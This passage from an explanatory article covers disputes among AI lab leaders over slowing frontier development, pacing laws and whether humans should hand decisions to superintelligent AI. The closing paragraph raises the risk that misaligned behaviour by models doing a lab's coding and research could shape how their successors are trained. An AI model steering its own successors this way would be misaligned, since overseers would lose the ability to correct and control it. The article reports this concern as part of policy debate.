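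The leaders also helped create the pressure they describe by choosing to raise money, sign computing contracts and promise investors rapid growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. Competition makes stopping difficult, but the companies could still do it.

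A joint slowdown would remove much of the penalty for being cautious, since customers could not switch to a competitor that had kept going. Competition therefore gives Amodei a good reason to ask for common rules, and it also gives his company an excuse to wait for them. In the November essay he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. By then the White House had issued an accord advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry, and had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

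Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who rejects this assumption, as Kokotajlo does, would see slower progress towards the same models as only a partial remedy.

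### Handing decisions to AI

In late November the leaders argued about how much control people should eventually give superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to such systems, and that in many cases it should. The report also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving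 a car. Axios stood by its report.

The leaders of all three companies said that people should stay in control, so their public statements are closer than the dispute suggests. Some employees' beliefs about the distant future are not company policy, and Altman and Wang had a commercial reason to make a competitor look extreme. Amodei had also written in September, before the dispute, that society must have a say in how people use AI.

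His distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable but hard to apply inside a lab. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Each piece of that work is a task, but together these tasks help determine what the next model will be like. Anthropic also warned that misaligned behaviour by its current models could affect how it trains their successors.
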